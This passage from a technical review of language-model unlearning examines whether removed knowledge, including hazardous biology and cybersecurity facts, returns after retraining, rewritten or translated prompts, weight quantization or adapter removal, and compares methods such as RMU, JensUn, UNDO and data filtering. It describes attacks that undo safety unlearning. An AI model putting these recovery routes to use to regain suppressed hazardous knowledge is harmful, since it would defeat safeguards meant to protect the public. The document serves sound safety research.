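Xiao and colleagues measure recovery by the rise in accuracy, which overstates the difference because some of the models started below 25%, the level of guessing, and a return to that level need not involve any knowledge. Measured from 25%, avoiding the dominant directions roughly halved recovery on the cybersecurity questions, from about 12 points to under 7. The average activation mattered only in biology. When the objective ignored the top components but not the average, accuracy after retraining was 35.4% on biology instead of 26.4%, but almost unchanged on cybersecurity.

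These results support the hypothesis but don't settle it. The method in this comparison already filtered dominant directions out of every weight update. Without that filter, ignoring dominant directions in the objective reduced accuracy after retraining on the cybersecurity questions only from 55.8% to 52.0%. The method also acts on activations, so the comparison is only indirect evidence about plain gradient ascent.

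Two other studies also link resistance to relearning with the direction in which unlearning moves the weights. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) argues that moving the weights far from their old values is not sufficient, and that the change should be concentrated in weights that matter for the forget set but not the retain set. *Spectral Unlearning* (2026) reports less recovery when the optimizer updates all the entries of a weight matrix jointly. One of the optimizers it uses, Muon, makes the singular components of each update roughly equal in size. This should help if a single dominant component makes unlearning easy to reverse, but the benefit could have other causes.

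Other findings are harder to reconcile with the hypothesis. JensUn, which trains a model to reply "No idea" to every forgotten question, looks like a clear case of shared displacement, but retraining largely failed to undo the unlearning. Perhaps the model learns the same reply through different changes for different questions.

The largest component of a weight change is not always the harmful one. *Spectral Unforgetting* (2026) describes a way to recover abilities damaged by fine-tuning that does the opposite of the OLMo 2 edit. It keeps the largest components of the weight change and discards the rest. In one matrix it kept 30 components and discarded 3,042, and the discarded ones together looked almost exactly like random noise. In the OLMo 2 experiment, too, the top component carried part of what the model had learned about the new facts. In the minimal network, the top component also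 stopped matching the shared push once training had withdrawn that push. Which components hide old knowledge may therefore depend on when the weight change is measured.

A direct test would apply the OLMo 2 edit to unlearning. An experimenter would make a model unlearn a set of facts by gradient ascent, varying the questions and answers so that they do not all depend on one stock phrase. Without any retraining, the experimenter would then remove the top component from the change in each weight matrix and ask the questions again. Undoing any part of unlearning is likely to bring some answers back, so the test would need two comparisons. One would remove a random component of the same size, and the other would shrink the whole weight change until the model matched the edited model on the retain set.

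The experimenter could also use only the outputs, averaging how unlearning changed them for half of the facts and subtracting that average from the outputs for the other half. If the hypothesis is right, both procedures should restore many answers, and more often than in a never-trained control put through the same steps. They should also work best for the unlearning methods and facts that show the most recovery under retraining. If retraining restores the facts but neither procedure does, even after the experimenter removes several components, then shared displacement is not the main reason the facts return.

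### Does a larger model forget less?

The number of weights may still matter, because a model with spare capacity can learn new things without overwriting old ones. More of the old knowledge may then survive for retraining to uncover. *Forgetting in Language Models* (Marek, Cho and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that a language model can store 2 to 4 bits per weight. By that estimate, a model with a billion weights can store at least 2 billion bits. The answers to 1,000 questions with 64 possible answers each take up only 6,000 bits.

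But a network with a large capacity doesn't necessarily have much to spare. Marek and colleagues trained models on English web text and then on Spanish, and found that a model of a given size forgot more English if it had first trained on more text. Among models of different sizes that had reached the same loss on English, the larger ones forgot less. Penalizing the model for departing from its earlier predictions on the original text reduced forgetting much more than size did, and almost eliminated it.

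*Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (2025) also finds an advantage for larger models. In fine-tuning, small models lost as much as 80% of the progress they had made in pretraining, while larger ones kept more of it. Mixing as little as 1% of pretraining data into the fine-tuning data reduced this forgetting.

Other studies find no such advantage. *RL's Razor* (2025) compared versions of Qwen 2.5 with 3, 7 and 14 billion weights as they learned to answer science questions. The larger versions started with better general abilities, but models of every size lost about the same amount of earlier performance for a given gain on the new task. *CapTrack* (2026) grouped models from several families by size and found no consistent relationship with forgetting, except that small models lost more in a few abilities, such as citing sources. Yun Luo and colleagues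 even found that larger models forgot more domain knowledge and reasoning, according to a survey table in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025).

The studies may disagree partly because they measured different things. The two that favor larger models measured how well a model still predicts its original training text, while the others tested particular skills. A larger model usually starts with more skill, so it has more to lose. Fine-tuning settings also matter. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026), a 14-billion-weight model still forgot badly under some settings, but with suitable ones it learned the new task about equally well with little or no forgetting. A high learning rate was especially harmful. Palit and colleagues likewise found that a higher learning rate deepened the collapse in their transformers, so some of the harm in larger models may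 also be a reversible loss of access.

All these studies measure forgetting in ordinary training. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) studied deliberate unlearning by comparing models of different sizes before and after they unlearned a set of texts. Before unlearning, larger models were better at reproducing the texts exactly and at answering paraphrased questions about them. If the reported trends hold, a model with ten times as many weights scores about 1.9 times as high on exact reproduction and 1.3 times as high on paraphrased questions. After unlearning, models of all sizes scored about equally low on the forgotten texts, and the larger ones did better on what they were supposed to keep.

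Models with equal scores after unlearning may still have different amounts of the forgotten text left in their weights. The larger models had initially memorized more, and they ended up at about the same level while keeping more of their other abilities. They could have erased more or be suppressing more. If they are suppressing more, and the displacement is shared, then a larger model should regain more of the forgotten text than a smaller one after the same retraining. Checking this would require a relearning test at several model sizes, each with a control never trained on the texts, because larger models may also learn the texts faster from scratch.

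## Does unlearned knowledge return when only the context changes?

Relearning tests change a model's weights, but the third prediction is about what happens when the weights stay fixed and only the question or its context changes. Changing the prompt gets many unlearned models to answer again. But much of the improvement comes from models that had stopped answering altogether, and in one experiment none of the prompts tried worked on a model that retraining restored almost completely.

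### How extinguished responses return

Besides Tulving and Pearlstone's cues, animal learning is another precedent for this prediction. In Pavlovian conditioning, an animal learns that a signal, such as a tone, predicts an outcome, such as food or a shock. If the outcome stops following the signal, the animal gradually stops responding. This is called *extinction*. The response can return in at least three ways.

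In *spontaneous recovery*, an extinguished response returns with only the passage of time. Pavlov's dogs stopped salivating at a signal that no longer brought food, but after a rest they salivated at it again. Quirk and Mueller (2008) cite this as early evidence that extinction inhibits a memory rather than erasing it.

*Renewal* is the return of an extinguished response outside the context where it was extinguished. *SSCC TD* describes a classic experiment by Bouton and Peck in which two groups of rats received 40 pairings of a tone with food in context A. Both groups then heard the tone 28 times without food, one group in A and the other in a different context, B. The second group responded to the tone again when returned to A. A control group received the same tones and food, but never together, much like Zhou's CONTROL history.

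*Reinstatement* follows exposure to the outcome alone. In the design described in *Explaining the Return of Fear with Revised Rescorla-Wagner Models*, animals learn to fear a tone and then go through extinction. Some of them then receive shocks without the tone, and those animals show more fear the next time they hear it. The effect is stronger if the shocks occur where the test will happen, so reinstatement also depends on context.

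These effects do not always occur. In *A novelty-retrieval-extinction paradigm leads to persistent attenuation of remote fear memories*, one group of mice explored an unfamiliar arena two hours before an extinction session that included a reminder of the tone. These mice showed no renewal or reinstatement, and no spontaneous recovery a month later. In people, tasks that do not involve fear typically produce renewal in only 45–65% of participants, according to *Left Inferior Frontal Gyrus Participates in Mediating the Renewal Effect*.

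### A second meaning for the same signal

Bouton (2002), in *Context, Ambiguity, and Unlearning*, argues that extinction adds new learning and leaves the old in place. A tone that first meant "food" and then "no food" is like a word with two meanings, and the context determines which one applies. He suggests that the same may be true of counterconditioning, in which a tone that used to precede a shock comes to precede something else. Counterconditioning is a closer parallel than extinction to unlearning methods that train a model to refuse or to give a wrong answer.

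The older Rescorla–Wagner model treats extinction as true unlearning, an assumption most researchers now reject, according to *The computational nature of memory modification*. Its learning rule adds up the strengths of all the cues present, compares the total with the outcome, and divides the correction among those cues. This is essentially the rule that trains a simple linear network, and it can still produce renewal if the context counts as a cue.

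Suppose training in context A gives the tone and A a strength of 0.5 each, for a total of 1. Extinction in context B then starts with the tone at 0.5 and B at 0. If the correction is split equally between them, extinction ends with the tone at 0.25 and B at −0.25, for a total of 0. The tone keeps half its strength because half of the correction went to B. The total is then 0.75 back in A and 0.25 in a new context, C. If extinction takes place in A instead, the tone and A both fall to 0, and the response does not return in any context.

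*Comparing ABA, AAB, and ABC Renewal of Appetitive Pavlovian Conditioned Responding* reports the same order in rats. Renewal was more reliable when the rats returned to the original context than when they entered a new one, and it did not occur when they underwent extinction in the original context and were then tested elsewhere. Adding up strengths can't fully explain renewal, because it also occurs when both contexts have the same history of rewards. Bouton's account covers that case because the context only has to determine which of the cue's meanings applies.

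Unlearning could leave a fact partly intact in the same way. If a developer uses only one type of question to train a model to forget a fact, some of what the model learns may be specific to that type of question rather than to the fact.

Postman, Stark and Fraser studied a similar effect with words in *Temporal Changes in Interference* (1968). People learned one set of word pairs and then a second set that paired the same cue words with new partners. They had trouble recalling the first partners immediately afterward, but recalled more of them after a delay. Postman and colleagues proposed that learners suppress the whole first set of responses while practising the second, and that the suppression takes time to wear off. A language model's shift away from a whole group of old answers is similar, but the model's old facts returned during further training rather than after a delay.

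### Counterparts in language models

| Finding | Closest counterpart in a language model | How close? |
|---|---|---|
| Renewal | The same question in another format or language, or after worked examples | Fairly close: the cues change and the weights do not |
| Reinstatement | The answer appears without the question | Loose: seeing the answer also helps a model guess |
| Spontaneous recovery | None, if the weights are fixed | No match |
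| Return of a suppressed word list | Old facts return while the model trains on new ones | Loose: it takes training, not time |

A stored model does not change over time, so waiting does not make a forgotten answer more probable. Its answers to the same prompt may still vary between attempts, because programs often choose at random among its likely answers.

The evidence for reinstatement is also weak. When Yoon and colleagues retrained a model on statements that often contained the forgotten names, the model still could not give those names when asked the original questions.

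Even the parallel with renewal is imperfect, because a rat learns about the tone in one place, whereas a model learns a fact in pretraining from many kinds of text. A translated question is therefore more like a new context than a return to the original one, and the animal results suggest that renewal is weaker in new contexts.

### Changing the question

Ye, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent*, made models unlearn facts about well-known people and then tested those facts in different question formats. One method, which trained the model to refuse direct questions, had less effect the more the format differed from the training data. It lowered the probability of the correct answer by 58% on direct questions, 34% on fill-in-the-blank questions and only 5% on multiple-choice questions.

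Gradient ascent on ordinary text lowered the probability by 49% on fill-in-the-blank questions and 20% on multiple-choice questions. Ye and colleagues attribute the difference to the form of the answer. Unlearning may make a model less likely to write "1947" as Stephen King's year of birth, but a multiple-choice question only requires the letter beside "1947", and unlearning did not make that letter less likely.

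Guessing could account for part of the gap. On a question with four lettered choices, a model with no knowledge still gives the correct letter a probability of about 25%. If the original model gave it 31%, complete erasure would lower that probability by only about a fifth. A control model that never learned the facts would show how large a drop to expect in each format.

Doshi and Stickland also tried translating questions into 11 languages, rewriting them in other styles, adding irrelevant text, and putting five questions and answers from another subject first. The table shows the most effective prompt change for each unlearned version of Llama-3-8B. The share of questions answered comes from dividing the accuracy on all questions by the accuracy on answered ones.

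| Topic and method | Most effective change | Correct, all questions | Questions answered | Correct, answered questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity, LLMU | Farsi | 1.0% → 17.8% | 2% → 38% | 51.4% → 46.8% |
| Hazardous biology, LLMU | Hindi | 3.0% → 37.4% | 5% → 77% | 59.4% → 48.6% |
| General biology, LLMU | Chemistry examples | 11.7% → 39.6% | 20% → 62% | 57.2% → 64.3% |
| Cybersecurity, RMU | Simpler vocabulary | 6.0% → 16.4% | 18% → 60% | 33.6% → 27.4% |
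| Hazardous biology, RMU | Mathematics examples | 10.8% → 21.3% | 36% → 70% | 29.6% → 30.4% |
| General biology, RMU | Law examples | 13.6% → 37.6% | 40% → 89% | 34.2% → 42.4% |

The first two rows contain the often-quoted increases of more than tenfold. Both came from the model answering more questions, since its accuracy on the questions it answered fell. That accuracy was still much better than guessing, which is another sign that LLMU had mainly stopped the model from giving valid answers.

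For RMU, the method that disrupts internal activations, accuracy on the answered questions about cybersecurity and hazardous biology was fairly close to guessing both before and after the change. The general-biology result is better evidence of a return, but it is the best of many attempts, and the questions the model answered may have been easier or harder each time. This test also lacked a control model that had never been trained on the material. But the worked examples came from unrelated subjects, so they could not have supplied the missing biology.

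In *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference*, Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan (2024) found similar effects after ordinary fine-tuning. They propose that a model infers from the prompt which task to perform, and that fine-tuning biases this inference toward the tasks in the new data. Making a prompt look less like that data, for instance by translating it, restored some abilities that had seemed lost. As in Bouton's account, the old and new behaviors coexist, and the context affects which one appears. But the restored abilities were mostly general ones, such as learning a task from examples in the prompt, rather than single facts.

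Xu and colleagues provide the clearest counterexample. In their experiment, 100 successive rounds of unlearning by gradient ascent reduced Yi-6B's accuracy on the forget set from 78.9% to zero. Accuracy stayed at or below 0.03% when they paraphrased the inputs, added text intended to bypass a model's restrictions, or supplied five examples from the forget set. Retraining on the forget set raised accuracy to 78.2%, and retraining on an equal amount of retain-set data, which did not include the forgotten texts, raised it to 75.9%.

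Unlearning this severe also ruins a model's performance on material it should keep, and a model that can barely produce usable text will fail in any context. Retraining may therefore have repaired general abilities as well as recovering forgotten material, and the two effects are hard to separate without a never-trained control. But the result shows that the third prediction can fail even when retraining easily restores a model's performance, so a developer can't conclude that the knowledge is gone just because no prompt brings the answers back.

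### Answers supplied by the prompt

A prompt can also give a model knowledge that it does not have in its weights. In *UnUnlearning*, Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) imagine a model that has perfectly unlearned what a tiger is but still knows about cats, stripes and size. If a user describes a tiger as a big, striped cat, the model can reason about tigers again. A model that had never seen anything about tigers could do the same. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that even perfect unlearning can't stop a model from using forbidden knowledge, and that developers also need to filter its inputs and outputs.

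This matters to a developer trying to prevent misuse, but it is not evidence of surviving memory. Tulving and Pearlstone also had to allow for guessing. An experimenter can do so by giving the same prompts to a control model that never learned the material. Suppose a new prompt raises the unlearned model's accuracy from 5% to 40% and the control's from 5% to 30%. Then 25 points of the increase could come from the prompt alone, and only the other 10 suggest surviving memory.

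The choice of facts and examples also helps. A model can't work out arbitrary answers, like the random birthdays in Deeb and Roger's experiment, from its other knowledge. Worked examples from another subject can teach the answer format without revealing the facts. An experimenter can also put a false version of the fact in the prompt. A model that repeats it is probably relying on the prompt, though it might do so even if it remembered the true answer.

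### Rounding the weights

Knowledge can also return without a new prompt or any retraining. Developers often *quantize* a model, which means rounding its weights to a small set of values to save memory. At 4 bits per weight, each group of weights has only 16 possible values.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, applied this to models that had unlearned the Harry Potter novels or a set of BBC news articles. Across the unlearning methods that also protected performance on the retain set, the models kept an average of 21% of the targeted knowledge at full precision and 83% after 4-bit rounding. They also tested a control trained only on the retain set. The table shows word overlap with the correct text, and higher scores mean the model remembered more. In the method names, "KL" means keeping predictions on the retain set close to the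 original model's, and "retain" means training on the retain set as usual.

| Model | Novels, continuing the exact text: full → 4-bit | News, answering questions: full → 4-bit |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8 → 85.3 | 63.9 → 54.4 |
| Control | 14.3 → 13.6 | 33.1 → 36.0 |
| Gradient ascent + KL | 13.0 → 75.6 | 27.1 → 50.9 |
| Gradient ascent + retain | 0.0 → 17.9 | 28.9 → 50.1 |
| NPO + KL | 12.4 → 70.9 | 36.6 → 53.7 |
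| NPO + retain | 0.4 → 66.0 | 46.1 → 51.4 |

After rounding to 4 bits, three of the four unlearned models could again reproduce much of the novels' text, which the control could not do at either precision. On the news questions, all four scored well above the control and close to the rounded original. This is strong evidence that the knowledge had survived unlearning. Rounding to 8 bits changed little. Gradient ascent with no protection for the retain set still scored zero after 4-bit rounding, but it had also reduced the model's score on the retain set to zero.

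Zhang and colleagues explain the return by the small size of the weight changes. Developers use low learning rates for unlearning to avoid damaging the rest of the model. If N is the number of bits and the largest weight in a group has size M, rounding moves each weight to the nearest multiple of

Δ = M / 2^(N−1)

For M = 200, the step Δ is 25 at 4 bits and about 1.56 at 8 bits. At 4 bits, every weight from −12.5 up to 12.5 becomes zero. If unlearning has moved a weight from 3 to 4, both values round to zero and the change disappears. At 8 bits, 3 becomes 3.125 and 4 becomes 4.6875, so the change remains.

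The size of the changes may not fully explain why the unlearning disappears. If a weight of 12 increases by 1, it crosses the boundary at 12.5 and rounds to 25 instead of 0. If weights lie at random positions between boundaries, a change of 1 alters only 4% of them after rounding to 4 bits, but each of those changes by 25. Rounding therefore removes most of the small changes and greatly enlarges a few, so the average change stays the same.

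Larger weight changes seem to help prevent rounding from restoring unlearned knowledge. Zhang and colleagues raised the learning rate but updated only the parts of the network most relevant to the forget set. With gradient ascent + KL, the score for reproducing the novels then stayed at about 16 after rounding, compared with 75.6 without these changes. But the rounded model's score on the retain set was also lower, at 35.5 instead of 51.3. Rounding also restored nothing in Xu and colleagues' model, perhaps because 100 rounds of unlearning had moved its weights too far.

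Research on human and animal memory gave no reason to expect that rounding a model's weights would bring back unlearned knowledge. Its experiments vary practice, cues and time, and none does anything equivalent to rounding every connection in a brain to one of 16 strengths. If anything, one would expect a less precise memory store to make recall worse, as it did for the original model. The result also differs from the recovery of facts not shown during retraining, because rounding can undo small changes whether or not they move many facts in the same direction.

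## Do methods that alter internal representations escape these predictions?

Some of these methods partly escape the predictions. Representation misdirection (RMU), the best known, fails most relearning tests. With newer methods, most forgotten facts have stayed forgotten when they were left out of the retraining data, but the published tests provide little evidence about how fast a model relearns the facts it is retrained on. The models that relearn slowly are those whose developers rebuilt much of the network or kept the material out of training.

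The comparison with people and early neural networks is weakest for methods that alter internal representations. In the classic experiments, forgetting came from the passage of time, learning something else or random noise in the weights, none of which is designed to make relearning harder. But an engineer can choose which internal directions to change, run a relearning test, and adjust the method until the facts no longer return. Stone and Jupp's theorems don't cover such deliberate changes, and in the worked example with overlapping facts, retraining restored nothing after a fact-specific displacement. Savings research therefore gives no reason to expect facts left out of retraining to return after a change designed to prevent it, or to assume that such a change erases them.

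### Pushing activations toward a random vector

As text passes through a language model, each layer produces a list of numbers for every token. These lists are the model's activations, and RMU trains on them directly:

1. Choose one or more layers and draw a random direction, u, which stays fixed.
2. Run forget-set text through the model. For each token t, penalize the squared distance between the activation h(t) and the vector c·u, where c sets the vector's length.
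3. Run retain-set text through the model. For each token, penalize the squared distance between h(t) and h₀(t), the original model's activation for the same token.
4. Adjust the weights to reduce both penalties, and repeat.

The full loss is

E_forget[Σ‖h(t) − c·u‖²] + α · E_retain[Σ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖²]

where α sets the importance of preserving the retain set.

This loss can leave stored associations intact because it doesn't refer to any answer. A model can satisfy it by diverting its activations whenever the text resembles the forget set. Training on this loss also leaves the layers above the chosen ones unchanged, because their weights don't affect activations lower down. When Lee and colleagues applied RMU to Gemma-2-2B, an open model with about 2 billion weights, they used layers 10 to 15, so anything stored above layer 15 stayed as it was. Because every fact has the same target, c·u, part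 of the change is a shared displacement, and retraining on a few facts can reverse it for many.

Most relearning tests fit this account. Xiao and colleagues used Deeb and Roger's design, retraining Llama-3.1-8B on a large part of the forgotten questions (T) and testing it on the rest. On Years, the questions about dates of events, RMU had lowered accuracy from 68.4% to 33.0%, and retraining raised it to 64.3%. The retrained model's advantage over guessing was then about 91% of the original model's. The figure was about 91% for cybersecurity too, and 64% for biology. RMU also did a lot of damage, cutting accuracy on the MMLU exam from 65.1% to between 45.5% and 56.8%.

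Lee and colleagues also found that RMU models quickly relearned Korean and multiplication. RMU models recovered less in Singh and colleagues' tests, which required written answers instead of multiple-choice ones.

A related method, circuit breaking, makes the activations on forget-set text perpendicular to the original ones. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) used it in *Deep Ignorance* to suppress knowledge related to biological weapons. Fine-tuning on WikiText, a collection of unrelated Wikipedia articles, soon undid the suppression.

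### Changing the minor components

Activations on forget-set text vary most along a few directions, which Xiao and colleagues call the *dominant components*. They call the many other directions, along which activations vary less, the *minor components*. Ordinary unlearning mostly changes the dominant components, which is why relearning undoes it so quickly.

Changes along minor components take longer to reverse, and Xiao and colleagues argue that retraining on related text may never reverse them, however long it lasts. Let ρ be the share of the variance along a direction that texts on the same topic have in common, and B the number of texts in each training batch. The ratio of useful signal to noise in an update along that direction is roughly proportional to

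√(Bρ / (1 − ρ))

If B is 16 and ρ is 0.9, the expression equals 12, and successive updates add up. If ρ is instead 0.01, it equals 0.4, and the updates mostly cancel out. Xiao and colleagues expect ρ to be high for dominant components, which carry features of the topic, and low for minor ones, which carry features specific to each text.

Their method, minor component unlearning (MCU), removes the dominant part of each activation before computing the loss:

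P(h) = h − Σ⟨h, vₖ⟩vₖ

Here v₀ is the direction of the average activation, the other vₖ are the top components, and ⟨h, vₖ⟩ is how far h extends along vₖ. In the MCU version of RMU, the forget penalty becomes ‖P(h(t)) − c·u‖². Moving h(t) along the dominant directions no longer changes the penalty, so training can lower it only by moving h(t) along the minor ones.

Xiao and colleagues also applied MCU to *MLP breaking*, which works much like circuit breaking but acts on the parts of each layer where researchers think models store many facts. In some runs they added a filter called CIR, which removes dominant directions from each weight update. The table shows accuracy on the held-out questions before and after retraining on T. Guessing would score 25%.

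| Method | Cybersecurity | Biology | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.6% | 64.0% | 68.4% |
| RMU | 28.7% → 54.6% | 26.7% → 49.8% | 33.0% → 64.3% |
| RMU + MCU | 28.8% → 53.9% | 28.0% → 48.7% | 30.8% → 54.9% |
| RMU + CIR + MCU | 31.7% → 43.3% | 32.2% → 39.5% | 31.7% → 33.7% |
| MLP breaking | 27.3% → 55.8% | 29.9% → 58.8% | 27.0% → 51.5% |
| MLP breaking + CIR | 20.2% → 37.2% | 22.1% → 29.7% | 32.7% → 39.4% |
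| MLP breaking + CIR + MCU | 25.9% → 31.6% | 22.8% → 26.4% | 25.9% → 30.9% |

Adding MCU to RMU made a difference of only about one point on the two hazardous subjects, but nine on Years. For MLP breaking, most of the improvement came from the CIR filter, which lowered accuracy after retraining by 19 points on cybersecurity and 29 on biology. Adding MCU lowered it by another 6 and 3 points, respectively. The filter also protected general ability. With MLP breaking and both additions, MMLU accuracy stayed within about a point of the original model's. Xiao and colleagues report that MCU also reduced recovery in Gemma2-9B and Qwen3-8B.

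The lowest scores are close to the 25% expected from guessing. If the held-out sets had about 157 questions, as Deeb and Roger's did, a model that guessed would often score three or four points above or below that. So the 26.4% on biology is not evidence that the model can still use the facts.

That doesn't make the 26.4% score evidence of erasure. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest option scores 46% on the public WMDP biology questions, and a model with no knowledge of the subject could learn that trick from T. If the trick also works on the subset that Xiao and colleagues used, a never-trained control might score well above 26.4% after the same retraining. The low score would then suggest that unlearning is still keeping the model from answering. The trick could also account for some of the apparent recovery with the weaker methods, but not for the recovery on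 Years, where every option is a date.

The theory behind MCU leaves the same possibility open. If the method displaces each fact separately, retraining on T will not bring back the others, even if every association has survived. But retraining on a forgotten fact itself trains the model on what is specific to that fact, and those updates need not cancel out. The second prediction, about unshown facts, could therefore fail for MCU even if there are still large savings on the facts in the retraining data.

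### A gentler loss on the outputs

JensUn, the method that trains a model to reply "No idea", acts on outputs, yet it resisted relearning better than RMU did in the same study. Singh and colleagues built it on the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities, P and Q, are:

JSD(P‖Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), where M = ½(P + Q)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. JensUn minimizes the JSD between the model's predictions and the refusal on the forget set, and between its predictions and the original model's on the retain set.

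The two divergences push on the model at different times. Let q be the probability that the model gives to the next token of the refusal. Singh and colleagues prove that the total size of the gradient on the model's output scores is 2(1 − q) for KL and q(1 − q) · log((1 + q)/q) for JSD. Putting numbers into these formulas gives:

| Probability of the refusal token | KL gradient | JSD gradient |
|---|---|---|
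| 0.001 | 2.00 | 0.007 |
| 0.1 | 1.80 | 0.22 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.27 |
| 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.007 |

The KL loss has its largest gradient at the start, when the refusal is still improbable. The model then still matches the original on the retain set, so the retain term provides no opposing gradient. Singh and colleagues found that these early updates damaged the model's general answers and that further training did not repair them. JSD's gradient starts small, which gives the retain term time to counteract it. After 400 steps, an automated judge rated the JensUn model's answers about as good as the original's, with a win rate of 0.53, where 0.5 means equal quality. The KL version scored 0.38.

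The gradients explain why JensUn can train for a long time without ruining the model, but they don't directly explain why its forgetting lasts. Longer training alone isn't enough to make forgetting last, since doubling the unlearning from 200 to 400 steps made JensUn resist retraining on the retain set but hardly helped the other methods. After retraining, the KL version still scored 51% and gradient difference 53%, and RMU's score only went from 24% to 23%.

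JensUn's unlearning may last because it does little damage to the model's ordinary answers, so later training has little to repair. When unlearning does damage those answers, training on ordinary questions has to move the weights to fix them, and that movement may undo the unlearning too. This can't be the whole explanation, because models unlearned with RMU also recovered little of the forgotten knowledge in these tests, even though RMU had damaged their answers about as much as the KL version had.

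JensUn also remained effective when Singh and colleagues rounded the weights to 8 or 4 bits. It was less effective with a larger forget set. In a test on famous people, before any retraining, the unlearned model still answered 6.1% of the questions when the forget set contained 10 people and 16.9% when it contained 20.

*BLADE* (Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee, 2026) also limits the forget loss, by no longer pushing on a token once the model's prediction for it is uncertain enough. The method stayed stable with a forget set four times as large and through four consecutive rounds of unlearning, but neither test involves relearning. BLADE freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices, called adapters, which amount to about 0.2% of a 7-billion-weight model. Switching the adapters off restores the original model, which Toufikuzzaman and colleagues count as an advantage. The original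 weights have therefore lost nothing, whatever the model outputs with the adapters on, and anyone who gets the adapters as a separate file can recover everything without training.

### Damaging the network and rebuilding it

Lee and colleagues' method, UNDO, follows from their finding that a new network trained to imitate an unlearned model relearns slowly. Training a new network costs about as much as the original training, so UNDO starts from a damaged copy. It has three stages:

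1. *Unlearn.* Suppress the unwanted ability with an ordinary method. The result is the teacher.
2. *Add noise.* Shrink the teacher's weights and mix in random values to make the student.
3. *Distill.* Train the student to imitate the teacher's outputs until it has regained most of the abilities it should keep.

The second stage changes the weights according to

θ_student = (1 − α)θ_teacher + αβN

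where N is a set of random starting weights, α is the amount of damage and β scales the noise. With α = 0 the student is a copy of the teacher, and with α = β = 1 it is a new network. The damage weakens all the learned features, including those that would speed up relearning. Distillation then rebuilds the features that the teacher's outputs require, and a teacher that has stopped producing Korean gives the student little reason to rebuild its Korean.

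Savings research gives a reason to expect this method to fail, but two details of the method weaken that prediction. Stone and Jupp proved that after random noise, relearning part of the old material tends to restore the rest, so distillation could bring back the forgotten material by retraining the student on what it should keep. But in the Korean and arithmetic experiments, the distillation text also included the forgotten material, with the teacher's suppressed outputs as targets. The method also damages the weights mostly by shrinking them. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, the student keeps 40% of each weight and adds noise at only 6% of the usual starting scale. After uniform shrinkage, relearning some associations made Stone and Jupp's linear networks worse on the others, though that result is only suggestive for language models.

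More damage made the models more resistant to relearning but took more training to repair. For Korean, resistance rose roughly in proportion to the computation used, and even α = 0.2 helped noticeably. For multiplication and division, resistance improved meaningfully only from about α = 0.55. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched a model trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, using 60–80% of the computation. It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data, whereas perfect filtering would need all of it labeled.

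The results were weaker on Gemma-2-2B, where Lee and colleagues had only enough computing power to distill on 300 million tokens, or 0.015% of the amount used in the model's original training. They therefore set α to 0.25. MMLU accuracy still fell from 55% to 49%, and with α = 0.6 it fell to 25%, the score expected from guessing. UNDO slowed the return of the hazardous knowledge, but other methods offered a similar balance between resistance to relearning and general ability. Lee and colleagues expect a developer with more computing power and the original training data to do better.

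These tests also show that a method's resistance to relearning can depend heavily on the attack. Lee and colleagues tried several attacks, as a real attacker could, and reported the most successful one for each method. Some of the attacks slightly shrank and perturbed the weights before relearning. RepNoise, which adds noise to internal representations, was much more vulnerable to these than to the others.

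### Keeping the material out of training

O'Brien and colleagues filtered the training data, which avoided the problem of removing knowledge later. They had a language model compile a list of key terms from biology papers relevant to weapons, then searched every training document for those terms. They kept all documents with fewer than two of the terms, which made up over 90% of the total. One version of the filter removed all the rest. A more selective version, which took more computation, removed only those flagged by a small classifier trained on expert-labeled examples. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model.

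O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without filtering. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests. The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on the kind of papers that the filter had removed, for up to 10,000 steps and about 305 million tokens. The models still resisted substantially, withstanding more than ten times as much training as safeguards added to finished models could. Fine-tuning on WikiText, which had undone circuit breaking, did not increase the filtered models' hazardous knowledge.

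Savings research would predict this, because a model that never learned something has no earlier learning to speed up later training on it. A filtered model is in effect the never-trained control that most unlearning experiments lack, though an imperfect one, since a filter can miss documents and the biology left in the training data may help the model learn what was removed.

Filtering also requires a developer to decide what to exclude before training, and it cannot be applied to a finished model. The filtered models still answered hazardous questions well when the prompt contained an abstract with the answer, much as Shumailov and colleagues' model can reason about tigers from a description. Circuit breaking blocked this use of the prompt, so the two methods complement each other. But no model, including those that combined the methods, withstood fine-tuning together with an abstract in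 the prompt.

### Comparing the methods

For each method, the table lists the hardest relearning test it passed and its clearest failure or limit. For MCU, the table shows the versions that also used the CIR filter.

| Method | What it changes | Strongest relearning test passed | Strongest test failed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | Activations in chosen layers | Unrelated questions: 11% → 14% | Retraining on T, Years: 33.0% → 64.3% | Short training, but a loss of 8–20 points on MMLU |
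| MCU | Activations, mainly along minor components | Retraining on T, biology: 22.8% → 26.4% | Retraining on T, cybersecurity, RMU version: 31.7% → 43.3% | Short training, and about a point on MMLU with MLP breaking |
| JensUn | Output probabilities | Retain set after 400 unlearning steps: 1% → 3% | Retain set after 200 unlearning steps: 0% → 23% | Short training, and about 2 points on MMLU |
| UNDO | All the weights, by damage and distillation | 500 steps on the forgotten material, close to filtered models | Gemma-2-2B: no clear advantage over other methods | 60–80% of full retraining at the strongest setting |
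| Data filtering | The training data | 10,000 steps on text about the excluded subject | Answer supplied in the prompt (not a test of memory) | Under 1% extra computation, but only when training from scratch |

The table can't be used to rank the methods, because the tests differ too much. In the hardest test of JensUn, Singh and colleagues retrained the model on about 40 forgotten questions. Lee and colleagues used about 8 million tokens of Korean, and O'Brien and colleagues used nearly 40 times that much text. O'Brien and colleagues warn that fine-tuning attacks are difficult to compare. RMU, for example, came second to JensUn in Singh and colleagues' tests but regained nearly all its lost accuracy on Years.

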